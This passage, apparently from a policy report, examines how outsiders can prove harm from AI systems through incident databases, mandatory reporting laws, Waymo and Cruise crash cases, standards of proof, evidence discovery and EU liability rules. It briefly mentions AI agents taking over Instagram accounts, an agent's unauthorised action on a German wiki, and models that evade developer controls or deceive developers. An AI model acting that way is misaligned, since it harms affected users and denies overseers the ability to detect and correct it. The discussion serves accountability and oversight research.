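The databases can, however, expose gaps in what companies disclose. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with these filings and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7 percent. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before or after the incident. Before the Instagram takeovers, Meta's filing described attacks on its AI systems as a possibility. Meta later added AI agents to its list of risks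 without acknowledging that such an attack had succeeded.

These omissions are not necessarily violations, because an incident can harm someone without mattering to Meta's shareholders. The filings also exclude companies that were privately owned, such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Reports that the law requires

Some laws require operators or their suppliers to report incidents whether or not a journalist has noticed. The idea has a good record elsewhere. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that aviation, where reporting helped to make flying much safer, inspired the AIID. The rules that apply to AI differ in what they let outsiders see and check:

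| Rule | Who must report | How fast | What the public sees | Who else might notice an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of driverless and driver-assisted cars that the order names | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | A table of crashes, sometimes with the description removed | Police, other drivers, hospitals, insurers |
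| US medical device reports | Manufacturers and importers, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | A searchable database of individual reports | Doctors and patients, who can file their own reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 | Employees, and outsiders if the effects are visible |
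| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | No individual reports | Employees, and outsiders if the effects are visible |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest-ranging harm | No individual reports | Affected people and the organisations using the system |

The EU's rule has had little practical effect so far. It covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirements for these systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of report go to different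 authorities, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

American medical device reports are the most open of the five, but they leave out most of the chatbots that worry psychiatrists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects the reports, had approved no chatbot for treating a mental disorder as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A death linked to ChatGPT therefore doesn't normally produce a device report. Even for approved devices, a report may record an injury but not whether the AI component contributed to it. The FDA also warns that its database can't be used to calculate rates, because it doesn't track how much the devices are used.

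Compliance with the California and New York laws is the hardest for outsiders to check. A car crash leaves a damaged car and usually another driver who wants compensation, but a model that evades its developer's controls inside the company's own network may leave no trace anywhere else. The regulator would then depend on the company's honesty or on an employee willing to speak.

Both laws also leave out a great deal. SB 53 covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt on the German wiki, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report in California. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.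 It does strengthen the case for them, but a rule limited to catastrophes might not have covered this episode, which would have fallen under a rule on any unauthorised action on somebody else's computer.

### Counting miles as well as crashes

Outsiders can learn much more from compulsory reports when they also know how much a system was used, as with driverless cars. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

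Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes them, so anyone can check the count. Waymo supplies the mileage itself, although California's regulators also collect figures for trips in that state. The human crash rate comes from police records and official estimates of how far people drive.

Suppose human drivers on the same roads have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and 82 percent fewer is about 194. With numbers like these, an outsider can work out how wrong the inputs would have to be to reverse the conclusion:

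- Waymo would have to be hiding about 886 injury crashes, more than four for each one it reported. Police, hospitals and injured people would know about many of them.
- If it had reported every crash but exaggerated its mileage, the true figure would have to be below 49 million miles.
- Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, and Waymo's method raises the human figure to allow for this. If about a third go unreported and Waymo had made no adjustment, its advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent.

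The choice of benchmark is a more serious weakness, because Waymo decides where its cars drive and can pause them in bad weather. If humans driving the same streets in the same conditions had only half as many crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's advantage would fall to 64 percent. That is still large, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes looks sound even though the company did the analysis.

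In an earlier study from 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, examined liability claims over about 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The claims come from people seeking compensation, so Waymo doesn't create these records and can't decide which claims exist.

The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would lead to only about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

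Crash rates also leave out failures that don't involve a crash. At least six of the incidents the AIID added between May and July name Waymo. They include a car that blocked an ambulance headed to a mass shooting in Austin and another that entered a flooded road and was swept away. Only one of the six titles, about a San Francisco cyclist, mentions an injury. These records describe dangers that a count of injury crashes would miss, but they can't show whether Waymo is safer than a human driver.

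### What Cruise left out

A company can also file a report on time and omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. Its staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. A law firm that investigated for the company found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings had planned to rely on the video to show it, but connection problems interrupted the playback, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen that part of the video and learned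 of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Allmendinger and colleagues note that Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

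Cruise's report omitted what the car did after the first impact, which was the part that showed a fault in the software. The omission would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the crash was already in NHTSA's table. Regulators found out because a video existed and more than one agency had asked about it. Under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a developer's report might be the only account of an incident that anyone outside the company receives.

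## Standards of proof and the legal consequences of withholding evidence

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash in San Francisco, while federal prosecutors took 13 months to get the company to admit it had filed a false report. An agency can restore a permit it suspended by mistake, but prosecutors must be ready to convince a jury. The effect of an outsider's evidence therefore depends on who judges it and what they are allowed to infer when the operator has withheld the rest.

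### Four standards of proof

A standard of proof is how confident a court or investigator must be before stating something as fact. Courts avoid giving it a number, but American judges did so for a survey published by the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff in 1982. The percentages below are rough averages of their answers.

| Standard | Judges' estimate | Who uses it | What a finding allows an investigator to say |
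|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A little under 50% (for probable cause, a similar American standard) | UN fact-finding missions, and international judges issuing arrest warrants | The evidence justifies charges or a fuller investigation |
| Balance of probabilities | About 55% | Most civil courts | This probably happened |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | American courts in some civil matters, such as punitive damages in Florida | This is highly probable |
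| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 90% | Criminal courts | The accused did it |

One trial can involve two standards of proof. The jury in Benavides v. Tesla could award compensation on the balance of probabilities but needed clear and convincing evidence to award the $200 million in punitive damages.

The choice of standard can also decide a case. In 2009 judges at the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, but left out genocide because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeals judges ruled in 2010 that this test was too strict for a warrant, which requires only reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime. The first judges then reconsidered the evidence and added genocide. The UN experts used the same low standard for the strike on Minab.

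The standards differ because mistakes have different costs. Let A be the harm from acting on a false claim and B the harm from failing to act on a true one. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, a decision-maker should act when the probability of the claim is above

A / (A + B).

When an insurer and a patient dispute a sum of money, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so the threshold of proof is 50 percent. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91 percent. If a regulator thinks missing a dangerous system is four times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, the threshold for inspecting is 20 percent.

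Suppose letters, interviews and a leaked memo make it 70 percent probable that an insurer's managers knowingly let a faulty program end patients' care. A regulator would be right to demand the logs, a civil court could award damages, and a criminal court should acquit. A newspaper could report that three former employees accuse the managers, since it can establish that the employees said so even if they are mistaken. These conclusions are consistent, and the acquittal would not show that the managers were innocent.

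In practice, the four would not have quite the same evidence. A newspaper can quote unnamed officials, but a criminal court would normally refuse to hear their statements through a reporter, because nobody could cross-examine them. Public authorities can also add evidence. Cen and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 cases from the state's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which no single claimant could have done. The review led to a figure of 93 percent for the system's error rate.

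Courts apply a standard of proof to each element of a claim separately. Suppose it is 70 percent probable that an AI system took part in a decision and, if it did, 70 percent probable that its output changed the result. A civil court could find both proved, even though the probability that both are true is only 49 percent.

If a study showed that a program had caused 60 of an insurer's 100 refusals, but not which ones, there would be a 60 percent chance that it had caused any given patient's refusal. A court that relied on that number alone would find each claim more likely true than not and make the insurer pay all 100 patients, including the 40 whose refusals the program didn't cause. Courts are generally reluctant to do this and look for evidence specific to the patient, such as a reviewer's note.

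### The Berkeley Protocol

An outsider who hopes to use online material in court has to handle it carefully from the start. The best-known guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020. Once an investigator has found something relevant, such as an AI agent's post on a public wiki, the main steps are:

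1. Collection. The investigator saves the whole page, including its address, underlying code and any media files, and records who captured it and when. A hash of the files will reveal later changes.
2. Preservation. One copy stays untouched and the investigator works on another. A log records everyone who handles the evidence, and somebody makes sure that the files will still open when a trial begins years later.
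3. Verification. The investigator examines the source (who posted this, and could they have known?), the file (does it show signs of editing?) and the content (does it fit other evidence?).
4. Analysis. The investigator combines the items into a timeline, map or network, and keeps what they show apart from what the investigator infers.

The Protocol does not set a standard of proof, and a court can still reject evidence from somebody who followed it perfectly.

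Procedures for preserving digital evidence help much less when the disputed fact lies inside a model. A user who follows every step to save a chatbot's reply can prove what appeared on her screen, but not whether the reply came from her own earlier messages, the company's hidden instructions or the model's training. An analyst can verify a video by comparing it with a street that still exists. Checking the reply in the same way requires the exact version of the model, with its settings and instructions, which the company may have retired. Even if that version survives, it may answer the same message differently each time, so one failed attempt to reproduce the reply proves little.

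She can partly make up for this by recording the product's version and promptly repeating the conversation, as outside testers do, and by keeping the harmless replies as well as the alarming ones. To learn why the reply occurs, she would probably need the company's records and therefore a court order.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

A court will not order an operator to disclose its files on suspicion alone. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because claimants need evidence to justify a request for access, and that evidence is in the files they want to see.

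In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split the nH Predict case in two. The patients would have had to show that the program replaced physicians in the care of the few named plaintiffs before they could seek evidence about everyone else. Until then, they would not have had the comparison they need to prove their case. The magistrate judge refused, writing that a split would "create more problems than it would solve".

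Derek Mobley has had trouble getting evidence for his lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He is suing over more than 100 rejections that he attributes to discrimination. When his lawyers asked for the data used to test the software for bias, Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The court accepted this reply, even though Workday's own fact sheet said the company had tested for bias. Workday also said that other applicants' records belonged to the employers, and the employers referred the lawyers back to Workday.

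Small pieces of evidence that outsiders already have can help them obtain more from the operator. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which helped persuade the judge that software might have made the decision. Black homeowners suing the insurer State Farm had a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black claimants were 39 percent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. Authors suing Meta over its training data found a hyperlink in a document the company had handed over, which led to an internal database that Meta had never searched for the case.

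The plaintiffs' discovery came after the judge had ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use, and the court did not allow further searches until November. An operator that delays disclosure can win on an incomplete record, even if the missing files eventually become available.

### Chubbs and Pickett

Two criminal cases about TrueAllele, the DNA-matching program, show what a successful request needs. In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. A laboratory found that he matched DNA from the victim's body, and that about one in 10,000 African Americans would match by chance. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele. The program made the match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. (A quintillion is a billion billion.)

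That gap matters if, as his lawyer said, the DNA was the only evidence against him. Suppose 50,000 men could have left the sample. With a match probability of one in 10,000, about five others would match by chance, so the match alone would make it only about 17 percent probable that the DNA was his. With TrueAllele's figure, there would be practically no doubt that it was his. Even so, the match would not prove who killed her, and TrueAllele also matched her husband.

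Chubbs's lawyer asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to provide it and, when they refused, excluded the program's result. In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision and required a "particularized showing" that the code was necessary to the defense. Chubbs's expert had called the code the only satisfactory way to check the result, but he hadn't explained how he would use it. The judges also counted the lawyer's good grasp of the published method against her, because it suggested that she could manage without the code. According to slides from Cybergenetics (2022), Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, so no jury weighed the evidence.

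Six years after the California ruling, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reached the opposite result in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver that police found after a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted the source code for a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote, and they ordered the code released under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* describes this as apparently the first such order from an American appeals court.

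The New Jersey judges also required a particularized need. They looked at whether expert evidence supported the request, how specific the request was, how the court could protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The two courts' tests were therefore similar, but Pickett had far better support. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already read the code of two rival programs, FST and STRmix, and could explain what kinds of faults to look for. The version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence was also newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. In effect, Pickett could show why he needed the code before seeing it because other defendants had won access to other programs.

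Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert see the code under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million fine for a breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years, which is a good argument for letting the expert run the code and search it by computer. Adams said the offer would not have allowed this.

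The ruling's best examples are open to dispute. A notice from Cybergenetics reports that prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that testing, not code review, had revealed the problems in FST and STRmix. STRmix (2021) objected that a claim about false results in 60 Australian cases came from a tabloid, and that a review of more than 20,000 cases elsewhere had found only 22 instances. If the prosecutors were right, the case for reading code is only slightly weaker, because testers learn only about the samples they try, and reading the code can help them choose which samples to try next.

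Still, defendants can sometimes challenge a result successfully without seeing the code. Criminal Legal News describes a 2024 federal case in which STRmix tied Francisco Ortiz to a gun on the assumption that five people had left DNA on it. His expert showed that there may have been six or more, and nobody had validated STRmix for that many. The judge excluded the result.

Running other programs on the same data might also have answered part of Chubbs's question. Cybergenetics' slides list eight other calculations. The simplest gave about 10,000 and the rest gave at least several billion, so TrueAllele was not the only method that produced an enormous number. Two versions of one rival program differed by a factor of about 1,700. That is alarming in principle, but it would not have helped Chubbs, because even the lower figure was in the hundreds of trillions. Cybergenetics has the most to gain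 from these comparisons, but an independent expert could repeat them without seeing its code.

### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that would make such substitutions routine:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The test stops if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the operator has.
2. The judge works out the least access that would reproduce the elements of the claim, and divides its benefit to the claimant by its risk to the operator. The actual request passes if its own ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high.
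3. The operator may offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or a secure test environment. It must be equally useful and must not lower the ratio. An operator that wants to reveal nothing can propose to accept an adverse inference instead.

In one example, a rejected job applicant suspects a screening program of discrimination. The minimum access would be the ability to send test applications to the program and to see the employer's instructions to it, and perhaps an anonymised sample of real applications. A demand for the source code or the model's weights would probably fail.

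Under this test, the minimum evidence for nH Predict would be the predictions, review dates and coverage decisions for a random sample of patients. The source code would add little, because the dispute is about what staff did with the output. The Minnesota judge came close to this minimum when she ordered disclosure of documents on the program's use but not of its code.

The arithmetic in the second step is less convincing. Suppose the minimum access has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, while a fuller request has a benefit of 50 and a risk of 10. The fuller request fails because its benefit-to-risk ratio is 5 instead of 10, even though it adds 40 units of benefit for 9 of risk. A judge would do better to ask whether each additional item is worth the risk it adds.

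The units are also unclear. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues measured the benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access. The published version allows other units but still explains benefit this way. But a claimant might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a copy of a large model and prove nothing with it, and could not recreate a deleted log at any price.

The first step has a worse flaw. If an operator has destroyed the only records that could prove a claim, the claimant could not prove it even with everything the operator has left, so under a literal reading the test ends there and the operator wins. The test also fits criminal cases badly, because a defendant like Chubbs is not bringing a claim and has no elements to prove. In those cases, judges could instead use the minimum needed to check the prosecution's figure.

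### Lost records and adverse inferences

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records in American federal courts. It applies only if the records cannot be restored or replaced and were lost because a party did not take reasonable steps to keep them when a current or foreseeable lawsuit required it to. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records before telling jurors to presume they were unfavorable or ending the case.

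Drawing conclusions from destroyed evidence follows the same logic as drawing them from silence. Suppose operators deliberately destroy half of their damaging logs but only 5 percent of their harmless ones. Damaging logs are then 10 times as likely to be deliberately destroyed as harmless ones, so deliberate destruction has a likelihood ratio of 10 for the claim that the logs were damaging. A careless engineer is about as likely to wipe one kind as the other, so careless loss has a ratio of about 1 and is little evidence either way. Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when evidence was lost through negligence, but the current rule does not.

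The intent requirement is logical but hard to meet, because the evidence of intent is usually in the operator's own emails. Even in Benavides v. Tesla, the judge did not find enough evidence of intent. The plaintiffs had also recovered the missing file, and Rule 37(e) covers only information that is permanently lost.

The rule doesn't help with records that an operator deleted before anyone could foresee a lawsuit. A Canadian judge said that the immigration department's daily deletion of Chinook material "may not reflect best practice" but ordered no change. A police force that uses Draft One can blame the software's default, though that is a poor excuse once the force knows that a particular report is in dispute.

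Records can be lost even after a lawsuit begins. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, but the newspapers in the case say they learned only in November 2024 that the company had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs. In May 2025, almost 17 months after the lawsuit began, the court ordered OpenAI to start preserving them. An outsider who expects to sue should therefore send a written request to preserve specific records at once, and ask for a court order if the operator doesn't confirm that it will comply.

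### Accidents that imply negligence

Claimants can sometimes win without records of what went wrong. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a court can infer negligence from the accident. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The claimant normally has to show that such accidents rarely happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that the claimant did not contribute to it.

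These conditions fit fairly well when a driverless car hits a parked vehicle in good weather, but badly when a chatbot encourages a delusion. In the chatbot case, the user helped shape the conversation, and nobody knows how often a carefully made chatbot would do the same.

Divided control, as between Workday and its customers, is another obstacle. Ybarra v. Spangard, a 1944 California decision, may offer a way around it. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. The court let him rely on res ipsa loquitur against all the doctors and nurses responsible for him, which left them to explain what had happened. A court could treat a software supplier and the company using its product the same way, but judges have seldom extended the idea beyond operating-room cases.

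### The EU's presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for people injured by products, making manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the directive covers AI and other software, and victims can recover for psychological harm.

Claimants first have to present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting its trade secrets. The directive also tells courts when to presume what the claimant can't prove:

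- If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

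The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The first is much stronger than Rule 37(e), because the claimant does not have to show why the manufacturer withheld the evidence. It is also the opposite of the rule in the Horizon cases, where English courts presumed that the computer was working.

The directive reduces this circularity by requiring a plausible claim at the start instead of proof. How much this helps will depend on what national judges consider plausible and excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or a purely financial loss, so it might help a family whose son became psychotic after using a chatbot but would not help an applicant like Mobley. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

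EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published draft bills, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* described many as making little progress. Draft bills still have to pass parliament, so some countries will probably miss the deadline. In those countries, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

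The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A chatbot released in November 2026 would remain under the old rules unless the company later modified it substantially. Since companies update their models often, courts will have to decide which updates are substantial modifications.

### Objections to forced disclosure

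Operators object that disclosure can destroy a trade secret, but protective orders address much of this concern. According to the New Jersey judges, STRmix's developers had to reveal their code in 2015, and a police laboratory in San Diego was still using the program in a case from 2020. The objection is stronger for a model's weights, because a leak would give away the working product, but a claimant can usually prove more with logs and test queries than with the weights.

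When the operator is a public agency, a court can also let the system stay secret but stop the agency from relying on it. Teachers in Houston sued over a secret formula that their school district used to decide whom to dismiss. Cen and colleagues quote the judge, who wrote in 2017 that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

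An operator can fairly object to the cost of a very broad request, such as one the newspapers suing OpenAI made when they asked it to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements. That objection is weak when the request is only for a sample. In Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, a 2003 employment case, the judge had the bank restore a few backup tapes first to see whether the rest were worth the expense, and later made the employee pay part of the bill. For an AI system, 1,000 randomly drawn logs would be enough to measure a failure rate of 10 percent to within about 2 percentage points.

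The objection that these rules are unfair to careful operators is harder to answer. A company that deletes conversations quickly to protect its users can look as if it is hiding something. A company that tests its software for bias creates evidence that opponents can demand, and Cen and colleagues warn that the ruling on Workday's tests gives companies a reason not to run any. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating a failure to test as evidence of carelessness, at least where a careful supplier would have tested.

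Presumptions may also become fairer as operators respond to them. A refusal to disclose is weak evidence of wrongdoing when most innocent operators also refuse. If a presumption puts operators that refuse at a legal disadvantage, fewer innocent ones will refuse, and a refusal will become stronger evidence. The presumption would still be unfair mainly to operators that lost their records honestly or can't afford to rebut it. A duty to keep logs would reduce the number that lose their records. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but lawmakers have postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.
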